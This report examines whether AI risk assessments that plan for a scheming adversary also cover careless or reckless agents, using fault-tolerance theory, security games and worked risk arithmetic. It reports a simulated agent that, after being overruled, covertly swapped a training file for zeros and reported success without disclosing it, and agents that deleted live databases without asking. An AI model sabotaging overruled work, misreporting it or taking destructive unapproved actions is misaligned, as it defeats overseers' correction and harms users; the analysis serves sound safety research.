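# Does planning for a coherent AI adversary also cover careless and erratic AI agents?

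## The claim and the two kinds of agent it compares

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Companies that build or use agents write risk assessments, which estimate what harm the agents could do and how much of it safeguards would prevent. Many of these assessments treat the agent as a strategic opponent with hostile aims, whether or not their writers believe it is one. They reason that any safeguard that stops a clever opponent will also stop a merely careless agent, so one analysis covers both.

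Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how wide a range of behavior that inference has to cover. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as an agent in an AI laboratory. The fictional team was about to train a model to remove its internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. The agent then found that the training job would load a file from a local cache without checking it against the approved version. It planted a file there that had the right shape but contained only zeros, so that the run would finish normally and remove nothing. The agent reported success without mentioning the swap, and disclosed it only when the project lead asked pointed questions before release.

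The other case is real. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live system for the test system and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. The agent itself reported the loss.

The simulated sabotage is weak evidence of how often such failures happen, since the researchers set out to find them. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the twelve models never did. But the case is a concrete example of the kind of agent assessors imagine when they plan for an opponent, and the destroyed database is an example of the kind they hope the same plan will cover.

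### Terms

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and with what abilities and aims. A bank that plans for armed robbers has a different threat model from one that plans for dishonest clerks, even if they have identical vaults.

A coherent adversary, or planner, is an AI assumed to pursue stable hostile goals across situations, to plan, and to avoid discovery. The Gemini agent partly fits this definition. It looked for a weak point, acted covertly instead of openly refusing, and wrote a misleading report. It doesn't fully meet the definition because it acted on one objection to one experiment and answered truthfully when questioned directly.

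An erratic agent is an AI whose harmful actions serve no stable goal and arise from error, confusion or inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure something close to this. They run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that varies. The paper's measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance, from 0 (all errors are consistent) to 1 (all are inconsistent).

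Suppose an agent writes code that should pass a certain test, and it passes in a share *p* of its runs. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the average error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance share of the error is *p*. An agent that always fails therefore scores 0, and one that fails one run in ten scores 0.9.

Rare failures therefore count as incoherent almost by construction, and a planner that attacked in one run out of a hundred, chosen at random, would get the same score as a careless agent. The measure describes how errors vary across runs, so it cannot settle whether a goal lies behind them.

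Even with that limit, the results favour taking the erratic agent seriously. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Within one family of models, the bigger ones were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they are extrapolating from models that newer generations have since replaced.

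Reckless actions fall between those of the planner and those of the erratic agent. A reckless action is a harmful one that breaks a stated or obvious safety limit in order to finish the task the user gave. The term comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In its review of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic defined recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's shorthand as ignoring explicit or common-sense safety constraints. Such actions are more than slips, since Anthropic examined the internal workings of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, and found signs that it represents them as transgressive while it carries them out. They differ from a planner's actions because they serve the user's goal.

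In practice, it is hard to tell whether an agent was erratic or reckless. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it met a mismatch in login credentials and went ahead without asking anyone. It deleted the data with a single call to the hosting service, which took nine seconds. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes the deletion as a mistake made after the agent misread its task. Notebookcheck reports that the agent later admitted to breaking every safety rule it had. The Verge advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account, and adds that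 the company eventually got its data back. Whether the deletion was erratic or reckless depends on what the model registered at the time, and a confession that a chatbot writes afterwards is poor evidence of that.

The last term, conservative bound, is an assessor's estimate of risk that the true risk cannot exceed, whatever the agent turns out to be like. An engineer who rates a bridge for the heaviest lorry on the road has a conservative bound for cars. Pessimism alone does not produce one, because an assessor who assumes a very clever agent can still underestimate the risk if some other kind of agent would do more harm.

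### The claim and where it comes from

In its strongest form, the claim is that a defence that holds against the cleverest opponent also holds against a clumsy one. Suppose a planner knows the safeguards, has every permission the erratic agent has, and searches for any sequence of actions that gets through. The planner could then do on purpose anything the erratic agent might do by mistake. If one of those mistakes led to disaster, the planner would have found it and used it. The safeguards stopped the planner, so no such mistake exists. The argument depends mostly on the step saying the planner would have used the mistake, which assumes that the planner wants every disaster a mistake could cause.

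The idea has its roots in computer security. Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, wrote about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines use to prove their identity to each other. Experts kept getting these protocols wrong, even though they run to perhaps five messages. One flaw, in a protocol that Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen years. They argued that protocols are hard to get right because they have to work over a network that an enemy may control. Such a network behaves like a computer that gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment, which they called Satan's computer. Murphy's computer is the ordinary kind, on which things go wrong by accident.

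One of their examples shows how planning for Satan can help with Murphy. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number next to it. A thief with a card-writing machine could put a stranger's account number on his own card, type his own PIN, and withdraw the stranger's money. Honest customers would hardly ever have exposed the flaw. The remedy, which interbank standards already required, was to include the account number in the encryption. This stops the thief, and it should also catch a card whose account number was garbled by wear or a faulty card-writing machine. It works in both cases because it detects a mismatch between the PIN and the account number whatever the cause.

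Anderson and Needham drew only a modest conclusion from such cases. They hoped that the lessons "may be helpful in tackling the more common problem of programming Murphy's". In closing, they suggested that engineers building fault-tolerant systems might gain insight from imagining a thoroughly wicked computer. They did not argue that a design that survives malice must also survive accident.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complained that people in the field assume the worst for six different reasons and mix them up, though the reasons support quite different conclusions.

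The most familiar reason to plan for the worst case is that something is optimising against you. If an unaligned AI is searching for a harmful action that its human reviewers will miss, you can't rely on devastating actions being rare, because the AI is looking for them. Shlegeris distinguished this from cases in which most of the possibilities happen to be bad and nobody is choosing among them. His example is AI training. Many of the models it could produce may be misaligned, but the process isn't selecting for those, so the risk depends on how common they are.

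The planner and the erratic agent differ in the same way. If a company's safeguards have ten gaps that an erratic agent is equally likely to stumble into, closing nine of them cuts the risk from that agent by about nine tenths. It does very little against a planner, which will use the tenth. In this respect the planner is the harder case, and the claim looks right.

Three of the other reasons are about where to spend effort. Someone who thinks disaster is fairly unlikely may do the most good by working on scenarios worse than the ones they expect. Someone whose plan depends on a hundred things all going right may want to prevent each unlikely failure in turn, which Shlegeris called "Murphyjitsu". And planners of all kinds tend to be too optimistic, a point he credited to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. None of these reasons implies that a defence against an opponent also covers accidents.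 If anything, Murphyjitsu is a reason to go through the accidents one by one.

The remaining reason does support the inference. A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. Even if this is unrealistically pessimistic, the cryptographer can defend the assumption as convenient, because a method that defeats this eavesdropper "works in any scenario less pessimistic than the one I solved". Shlegeris made the same argument about alignment, saying that solutions that work under pessimistic assumptions also work in easier situations, but not necessarily the reverse. A commenter on the same post added that the worst case is often far simpler to think about than a realistic one.

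The cryptographer's answer depends on the word "less", which requires the scenarios to lie on a single scale of pessimism. Eavesdropping scenarios do, because a spy who reads all the messages learns everything that a spy who reads half of them does. It is much less obvious that an erratic agent is a milder version of a planning agent in the same sense. Shlegeris did not address that case.

He did pass on a relevant distinction from Mary Phuong, between when to believe that things will go badly and when to direct effort at worlds where they do. The cryptographer's assumption is about where to direct effort, but a risk assessment has to address belief, because its readers want to know how likely harm is. An assessor who adopts the planner as a convenient design target and then reports the result as an estimate needs to justify using an assumption about effort as a belief about what will happen.

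Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on safeguards against misaligned AI, is among those who rely on the claim. Its *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* holds that techniques that work under its pessimistic assumptions would also suffice if those assumptions were false. Google DeepMind's *Risk Areas*, a summary of its 2025 safety report, lists misalignment separately from mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without realising it. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 counted "more innocent mistakes" among the causes of the threat, but its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview excluded "honest mistakes".

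### Three readings of the claim

People who accept the claim can mean three different things by it, and the evidence for one does not transfer to the others.

On its narrowest reading, the claim is about a single action. If a safeguard stops a planner from deleting a database, it stops an erratic agent from deleting the same database. This is plausible where the safeguard responds to the action itself, like the bank's check on the account number, but less plausible where it responds to signs of intent. Lynch and colleagues make the related argument that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead.

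A wider reading is that an erratic agent will do no more total harm over a year of use than a planner will. Whether that is true depends on how often each agent issues a destructive command, as well as on how strong the safeguard is. Suppose, for illustration, that a check stops 99 of every 100 destructive commands, whoever issues them. A planner that waits for a good opportunity and tries once a year causes 0.01 disasters a year on average. An agent that issues the command by mistake ten times a year causes 0.1. The single-action reading holds here because the check works equally well against both agents, but the wider reading fails because the erratic agent causes ten times as many disasters.

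The widest reading of the claim is that the final risk estimate for a planner is a conservative bound for any agent. Such an estimate usually depends on both the strength of the safeguards and the chance that the model is a planner. Suppose that a planner would get past the safeguards one time in ten, and that the assessor estimates from tests a one in a hundred chance that the model is a planner. The assessor multiplies the two and reports a risk of one in a thousand. The hundredfold reduction comes from evidence about hostile goals, and that evidence does nothing to reduce the risk from a model that has no hostile goals but makes mistakes.

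## When the claim is true: the worst case over all possible behaviour

One version of the claim is easy to prove. Suppose the safeguards, the agent's permissions and a period of time, say a year, are fixed. A behaviour, *b*, is any complete way the agent might act over that year, and L(*b*) is the harm *b* would cause on average, since chance affects both what the agent does and what its reviewers catch.

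An erratic agent's way of acting is one of these behaviours. The largest number in a set is at least as large as any other number in it, so

max L(*b*) ≥ L(erratic)

where the maximum runs over every behaviour open to the agent. It makes no difference that an erratic agent acts at random. Its expected harm is then a weighted average over the behaviours it might fall into, and an average can't exceed the largest thing in it.

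The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants, or on whether it wants anything. An assessor who knows the left-hand side therefore has a conservative bound for careless agents, reckless agents and kinds of agent nobody has thought of.

A planner has a goal of its own, which we can write as U(*b*), and it picks the behaviour that makes U largest. The harm it causes, L(planner), is the value of L for that behaviour. Neither the planner nor the erratic agent can cause more harm than the maximum of L, but either could cause more harm than the other. L(planner) is sure to reach the maximum only when the planner's best outcome is also everyone else's worst. That is true by definition for a harm-maximiser, because its U is L. For a planner with other aims it would be a coincidence, just as a human attacker's gains seldom match the defender's losses exactly.

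### A worked example

Suppose a company's agent does 200,000 tasks a year and can do harm in two ways. Act A destroys a database, causing a loss of 100 in arbitrary units. Someone always notices, and a planner gains nothing from the act. Act B plants a hidden flaw in the company's software. The loss is 1,000 if nobody notices the flaw and zero if someone does, and reviewers notice it nine times out of ten.

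The planner values an unnoticed flaw at +10 and getting caught, in either act, at −20. Act B is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17 to it, and act A is worth −20. Doing neither is worth 0, so the planner does neither, and the harm for the year is 0.

The erratic agent makes no such calculation. It destroys a database by mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, or twice a year on average, so the expected harm is 200. An assessor who analysed the planner correctly but relied on that analysis to cover the erratic agent would have reported no harm.

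The true maximum is at least 200, because a harm-maximiser can copy the erratic agent. It is in fact far higher, since a harm-maximiser could do A on every task and cause 20 million in harm if the company kept restoring its databases and never switched the agent off.

That figure is a valid bound, but it is too large to be useful. Better safeguards can lower it. Suppose the company permanently switches the agent off the first time anyone notices either act. The worst behaviour is now to keep planting flaws until a reviewer catches one. Each attempt does 100 of harm on average and leaves a one in ten chance of another attempt, so the total is 100 + 10 + 1 and so on, or about 111. The erratic agent can now destroy only one database, and it has about an 86% chance of doing so within the year, so its expected harm is about 86.

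| Agent | What it does | Expected harm, agent never switched off | Expected harm, agent switched off when caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with its own aims | Neither act | 0 | 0 |
| Adversary that tries B once regardless | One hidden flaw | 100 | 100 |
| Erratic agent | A, once per 100,000 tasks | 200 | about 86 |
| Harm-maximiser | Whatever does most harm | 20,000,000 | about 111 |

### How a bound turns into one term of a sum

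Few assessors would report zero expected harm just because their imagined planner made no attempt. As a precaution, they more often assume an adversary that tries B once whatever the odds, which gives an expected harm of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Tests have found little sign of hostile goals, so the assessor puts the chance that the model is such an adversary at 1% and reports an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 = 1.

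The arithmetic is right, but the answer is to a narrower question. If the model is an adversary with probability *q* and something else otherwise, the expected harm is

*q* × L(adversary) + (1 − *q*) × L(something else)

The assessor has reported the first term. If "something else" is the erratic agent, the second term is 0.99 × 200 = 198, and the total is 199.

A true maximum is a limit on the average harm the model will do, whatever the model is like, so it covers the erratic agent. Once the assessor has multiplied it by 1%, the result is only the harm we should expect from the possibility that the model is an adversary, so it no longer covers the erratic agent.

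More pessimism about the adversary doesn't fix this, because it raises only the first term. Suppose the assessor had started from the full 20 million. At a probability of 1%, the reported figure would be 200,000, which is above the true figure. But at one in a million it would be 20, well below the 200 a year from mistakes. Whether the discounted number is high enough depends on the relative size of the two terms.

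The reported risk also moves in the wrong direction as the evidence improves. If further testing cuts the probability of an adversary from 1% to 0.01%, the reported risk falls from 1 to 0.01, while the true expected harm rises from 199 to 199.99.

It is sound either to keep the maximum without multiplying it by anything, or to multiply and then add the missing terms. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach in a trial safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The case is for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. It allots half of that to harms involving human malice and divides the other half equally between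 scheming by the AI and plain mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each.

They also say that the shares can be added only if every harmful scenario is assigned to exactly one branch, with mixed cases assigned by their dominant cause. They list as an open weakness that nobody has tested this rule on mixed cases. Reckless actions look like such a case, because they fit neither branch cleanly. For the scheming branch, Barrett and colleagues assume that the AI is misaligned and argue that the controls would hold anyway. Their accounting method is sound, but for mistakes they supply only the target and leave the argument to a separate safety case.

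Published risk ratings are often hard to classify as worst cases or weighted estimates. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A worst case over all possible behaviour would change only if the incidents had exposed a gap in the safeguards or a new ability, not because a model had behaved worse than expected. A rating that responds to conduct is at least partly a weighted estimate, and its readers need to know which terms it includes.

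### What the bound needs

L has to count the same harms for both agents. An assessor worried about sabotage may count only hidden flaws. The maximum of that narrower function still bounds the hidden flaws an erratic agent might introduce, but it doesn't cover other harms, such as destroyed databases.

The imagined adversary also needs the access that the real agent will have. If the assessor assumes the agent is confined to a test system, and staff later give the deployed agent a password for the live system, the behaviours the assessor considered will not have included act A.

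The number of chances has to match too, and this is easy to overlook, because people picture an attack as a single event. The adversary that tried B once had one attempt, while the erratic agent had 200,000 occasions to go wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula. If query *i* produces the harmful behaviour with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is

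1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*)

For the erratic agent, every *p* is one in 100,000. The chance that it destroys at least one database in a trial of 1,000 tasks is about 1%, so even a careful trial of that size would almost certainly find nothing. Over the year's 200,000 tasks, the chance is about 86%.

Jones and colleagues try to close that gap. They measure how likely each test query was to go wrong, not just whether it did, and they found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse forecasts. This would be a useful way to estimate how often an agent makes a rare mistake. It is still only an estimate, though, and the forecasts for the single most dangerous query in a large set were too low about a third of the time.

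The hardest condition to meet is that the maximum must cover all possible behaviour. When testers attack the safeguards and report their best result, they have found the largest L only among the behaviours they tried. That is a lower limit on the true maximum, but the inequality requires an upper limit. The erratic agent may accidentally produce a larger L than their best attack. Testers who are asked to think like a planner will work on act B and report 100. They would have no reason to submit act A, because any reviewer would notice it.

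Under the last conditions, the assessor can't lower the figure on the grounds that a planner would be afraid of getting caught, because that fear is part of U but not L. The assessor also can't lower it on the grounds that the model seems unlikely to want to do harm, which would repeat the discounting error.

Searching through possible behaviours will never establish this bound, but engineers can get one by limiting what any behaviour can do. In the robot safety case, Barrett and colleagues include physical limits on the machine's output that its software can't override. They describe these as a backstop against defective code "whether the defect arose from scheming or mistakes". If the arm can't push hard enough to injure anyone, nobody has to list the ways the code could be bad. Their claim about code review, by contrast, rests on how many deliberately planted flaws the reviewers catch,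 so its reliability depends on how well those flaws were chosen.

### A sound version: arbitrary faults

Computer scientists have had a worked-out theory of this kind for more than forty years. It began with systems that must not fail, such as missile defences, in which several computers do the same calculation and take a majority vote. The vote is only useful if the working computers all start from the same input, but a broken component can send them different values.

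Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, turned this into a story about generals who are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors, and the traitors "may do anything they wish". A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that must be the order he sent.

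With three generals and one traitor, this can't be done. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that he was told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. He must attack in the first case to obey a loyal commander, so he must also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat in the second case, where he really was told to. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things.

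Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two correct copies of the order and one that may be false, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report their orders honestly, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same decision.

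A system generally needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines to survive *f* faulty ones. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why for networks like the internet, where messages may be late. Out of *n* machines, the *f* faulty ones may never reply, so the system must be able to act on *n* − *f* replies. But the silent machines may only be slow, and the *f* faulty ones may be among those that replied. That leaves *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which must outnumber the *f* faulty ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

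The word "anything" makes this an instance of the inequality. The proof covers every message a faulty machine could send, so it holds whether the machine has a burnt-out chip or an intruder at the keyboard. Castro and Liskov offered their method as a defence against both malicious attacks and software errors. They assumed a harm-maximising adversary who can coordinate the faulty machines. They did not assume that fear would restrain the attacker, and they did not estimate how likely an attack was.

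Lamport and colleagues thought that protection against arbitrary malfunction inherently required a lot of resources, and that the only way to require fewer was to assume something about the type of failure, for instance that a computer may stop answering but never gives a wrong answer. Castro and Liskov later reduced the slowdown for a file system to 3%, though it still needed four machines to survive one fault. Someone assessing an AI agent can likewise save effort by assuming that the agent plans, but the assessment then leaves out agents that fail in other ways.

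The guarantee also covers only the harms in its definition. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty machine could still leak private data, and that a faulty user could still write garbage into a shared file, which every machine would then store.

An AI agent is often in the position of that user. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent whose job is to free disk space. It finds a backup folder called "active", takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress, and deletes the only usable restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to give it, so computers running a fault-tolerant protocol would all agree on the command and delete every copy of the data.

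### Selfish participants and broken ones

The step from arbitrary faults back to planners has a close parallel in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005). The paper is about building services run jointly by people who don't answer to one another, such as students in a dormitory who store backups on each other's computers. Some of the computers will be broken, and many more will belong to people who would use everyone else's disk space and offer none of their own.

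Neither existing approach was adequate. The Byzantine approach counted every departure from the rules as a fault and needed a limit on the number of faults, but no limit was believable when everyone had a reason to cheat. The other approach treated participants as self-interested and gave them incentives to cooperate, but a single broken computer that ignored its incentives might disrupt the service.

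They separated the two in the BAR model (for Byzantine, altruistic and rational). Rational participants break the rules only when doing so benefits them, according to a known utility function. Byzantine participants may do anything, for any reason or none. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when cheating would benefit them, but the system Aiyer and colleagues built doesn't rely on there being any. It works even if every other participant is selfish, as long as no more than (*n* − 2)/3 of the *n* participants are Byzantine. It uses incentives to keep selfish participants to the rules, and enough redundancy to tolerate the Byzantine ones. Their prototype, with ten computers, could lose three and still recover everyone's files.

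In this report's terms, a rational participant is a planner whose U the designers know, and a protocol that only has to satisfy rational participants is a safeguard tested only against planners. The erratic agent is Byzantine. So is a harm-maximiser, because Aiyer and colleagues put anyone with an unknown utility function in that class, including someone who values harm for its own sake. They also class colluding rational participants as Byzantine.

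Few AI assessments could meet this strict standard. In the worked example, the planner stayed harmless because the assessor knew that it valued success at +10 and getting caught at −20. Nobody has figures like that for a real model. Under the BAR model, a planner with unknown goals is classed with the erratic agent, and the assessor has to allow for anything it might do.

Aiyer and colleagues also insist on proof, arguing that testing a protocol against attacks its designers thought of isn't enough because participants can devise tactics of any subtlety. Proofs are possible for their protocols because the rules are short and every legal message is known in advance, but no one has a comparable list of what an AI agent can do with a command line.

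### When all the copies fail together

Both theories assume that no more than *f* machines will go wrong at once. The mathematics doesn't establish this, so somebody has to argue for it from facts about the machines. Castro and Liskov assumed that machines fail independently. To make that reasonable under attack, they recommended that each machine run different software on a different operating system, with a different password and administrator.

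A company that deploys many copies of one AI model, and perhaps uses more copies to check the work, has done roughly the opposite. Suppose four copies vote on whether a command is safe, and each is wrong 1% of the time. A system of four tolerates one fault. If the copies err independently, two or more are wrong together in about 6 cases in 10,000. If they all err on the same commands, all four are wrong in 100 cases in 10,000, so voting is no more reliable than using a single copy.

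Which of these is closer to the truth depends on the kind of mistake. Hägele and colleagues split errors into bias and variance. Extra copies tend to outvote errors that come from variance, but no number of copies will remove bias. Voting therefore handles truly erratic slips well, but it doesn't help when every copy misreads a misleading folder name in the same way.

Using a variety of models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while chance would give one third. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found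 a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, and the best single model got 90.5%.

These are tests of knowledge, and a multiple-choice question has only a few possible wrong answers. Agents working on a live system can go wrong in many more ways, so their mistakes may overlap less. But the figures are still far from the independence that a limit on *f* would require.

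The Colombian results suggest what might work better than a majority vote. On 98.4% of the questions at least one of the fifteen models was right, so when the majority was wrong, the correct answer had usually been outvoted. A safeguard can instead stop an action when any one reviewer objects, though this causes more false alarms. He and Yu built a system that works partly like this. Its reviewers come from different model families and play different roles, some of which have a veto. It treats reviewers from the same family as likely to fail together unless there is evidence to the contrary. In trials on invented but realistic changes to computer systems, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%.

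That is a large improvement, but it is a rate measured on a set of test cases, so it is the same kind of evidence as the testers' best attack, not a guarantee like the theorem. A coherent adversary would exceed the limit on faulty machines by more than shared mistakes do. If hostile goals came from training, every copy would have them, and all *n* machines would be faulty. A bound that covers that case has to depend on something the copies don't control, such as a permission that none of them holds.

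## Harms that a planner has no reason to cause

The greatest harm that any possible behaviour could cause is an upper limit for every kind of agent, but a planner is sure to cause that much only if it gains exactly what the defender loses. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this is a special case called a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss in every outcome. Poker between two people at home is an example, because each wins whatever the other loses.

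In a general-sum game, the two sides' results can be related in any way. For example, a burglar might get £200 for a laptop that costs its owner £1,000 to replace. He gets nothing for leaving a tap running, although a flooded house would cost the owner far more than the laptop. A householder who thinks only about what burglars want will buy good locks, which don't prevent floods from taps left running.

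### What a defender can guarantee

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) gives a small game that shows why the difference matters. In a Stackelberg game, one player publicly commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Security often works like this, because guards have to settle on their patrols before an attacker picks a target. In each cell below, the first number is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

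| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the defender always plays top, the attacker goes left, because she gets 1 there instead of 0, and the defender gets 2. He can do better by committing to choose between top and bottom with a coin toss each day. The attacker knows about the coin but not how it will land. Going left is now worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 to her, and going right is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. She goes right, and the defender averages ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5.

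The defender averages that 3.5 only if the attacker makes the choice that is best for her. If she miscalculates and goes left, he averages 1.5, less than the 2 he could have guaranteed by always playing top. Planning for a competent opponent has made him more vulnerable to an attacker's mistakes.

Now suppose the game is zero-sum. The defender's payoffs stay the same, and the attacker's payoff in each cell is the negative of the defender's. The attacker always prefers left, and the defender's best plan is always to play top, which gets him 2. If she goes right by mistake, he gets 4.

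The same is true of every zero-sum game. The attacker's best reply is the one that leaves the defender with the least, so any other reply leaves him with at least as much. A defender who plays his best strategy against a perfect attacker will therefore do at least as well against any other attacker.

A defender in a general-sum game can still guarantee himself a payoff by choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means always playing top. This gives him 2 instead of the 3.5 he could expect if he took into account what the attacker wants. An assessor who works out what a planner would do and reports the resulting harm is like the defender who counts on 3.5. The assessor's estimate may be right for a planner, but it is not an upper bound on the harm from an agent that goes left.

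### Plans for a perfect attacker, tried on real people

Since August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport had scheduled security staff with software that assumed an attacker would know the patrol plan and make the best possible choice against it. This gave Pita and colleagues a practical reason to ask how such plans would do against people, who often don't make the best possible choice.

They turned the airport into a game about pirates and treasure. Three pirates guarded eight doors, one for each terminal, and a player chose one door to rob. The player gained points for choosing an unguarded door and lost points for choosing a guarded one. The pirates' gains and losses usually weren't the reverse of the player's. At one door, for instance, the player stood to win or lose 3 points, while the pirates would gain 1 if they caught the player and lose 5 if they didn't.

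The players were engineering students at the University of Southern California. They started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents a point, so they had some incentive to think about their choices. Depending on the game, a player saw 0, 5 or 20 patrols before choosing, or learned the exact chance of meeting a pirate at each door. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games.

One of the four sets of payoffs was zero-sum. The researchers designed the other three so that a tiny departure from the attacker's best choice could hurt the pirates badly. At worst, the pirates would lose an average of 4.56 points in the first set, 4.21 in the second and 3.16 in the third.

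The plan for a perfectly rational attacker assumed that the player would find the most profitable door and break ties in the pirates' favour. The robust plans allowed for any door within 2.5 points of the player's best, usually three or four of the eight, and protected the pirates against the worst of those. Some of them also assumed that people with little information lean towards thinking the guards are spread evenly. The maximin plan, which is the one for a harm-maximiser, made no assumption about what the player wanted and made the pirates' worst door as good for them as possible.

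The table gives the results for the first set of payoffs, with 40 players who knew the exact odds. The robust plan shown is the one that did best.

| Plan | Score predicted for the pirates | Average score against real players | Players whose choice was at least as good for the pirates as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a perfectly rational attacker | 0.39 | −2.19 | 12.5% |
| Robust | −0.30 | −0.33 | 95% |
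| Maximin | −1.63 or better | between −1.63 and −1.00 | 100% |

The plan for a perfect attacker was expected to do best of the three but did worst in practice. Only five of the forty players chose a door that was as good for the pirates as the plan assumed. The plan left some doors almost unguarded because a perfect attacker had no reason to prefer them, and at one of these the pirates would lose 5 points on average. The pirates would have done better with maximin, which could not have lost more than 1.63 points on average whatever the players did.

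The result was similar in the second set of payoffs. When the researchers pooled the two sets, the best robust plan beat every other plan by a statistically significant margin whenever the players had seen any patrols. But in the third set, where mistakes hurt the pirates least, the plan for a perfect attacker beat every other plan in the original experiment when players knew the odds. The researchers then tried another robust plan on 40 new people and got −1.35 against −1.5, a small margin for a plan they picked after seeing the first results. In the zero-sum set, the perfect-attacker plan and maximin were the same, as the theory requires.

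Later researchers disagreed about how to deal with imperfect attackers. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, describe two competing approaches. One builds a model of how people choose into the calculation, and the other looks for plans that hold up without such a model. The modelling approach is still in use. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses a standard model called quantal response, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

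e^(−λ × cost)

where the cost is the attacker's own and λ measures how rational the attacker is. When λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best one.

In most of these models the attacker still wants the treasure. With any λ above 0, the worse an action is for her, the less likely she is to take it. The robust plans likewise guard only against her choosing doors that are nearly as good for her as the best one. A margin of 2.5 points would not cover an agent that deletes its own user's database, because that mistake is not a slight misjudgment of the odds.

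Pita and colleagues prove that once the margin is more than twice the largest payoff the attacker could win or lose, every door counts as a possible choice and the robust plan becomes maximin. In their game, where no payoff was larger than 10, that means a margin of over 20 points. A planner has to treat an erratic agent as if the margin were that wide, unless there is independent evidence about which mistakes it makes.

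Game theorists also have an older idea, the "trembling hand", in which a player sometimes does something unintended for reasons unrelated to her aims. That is closer to an erratic agent. Pita and colleagues preferred specific predictions of how an attacker would go wrong, arguing that security forces usually know something about who their adversaries are and what they want. People who assess AI agents seldom know this much about them.

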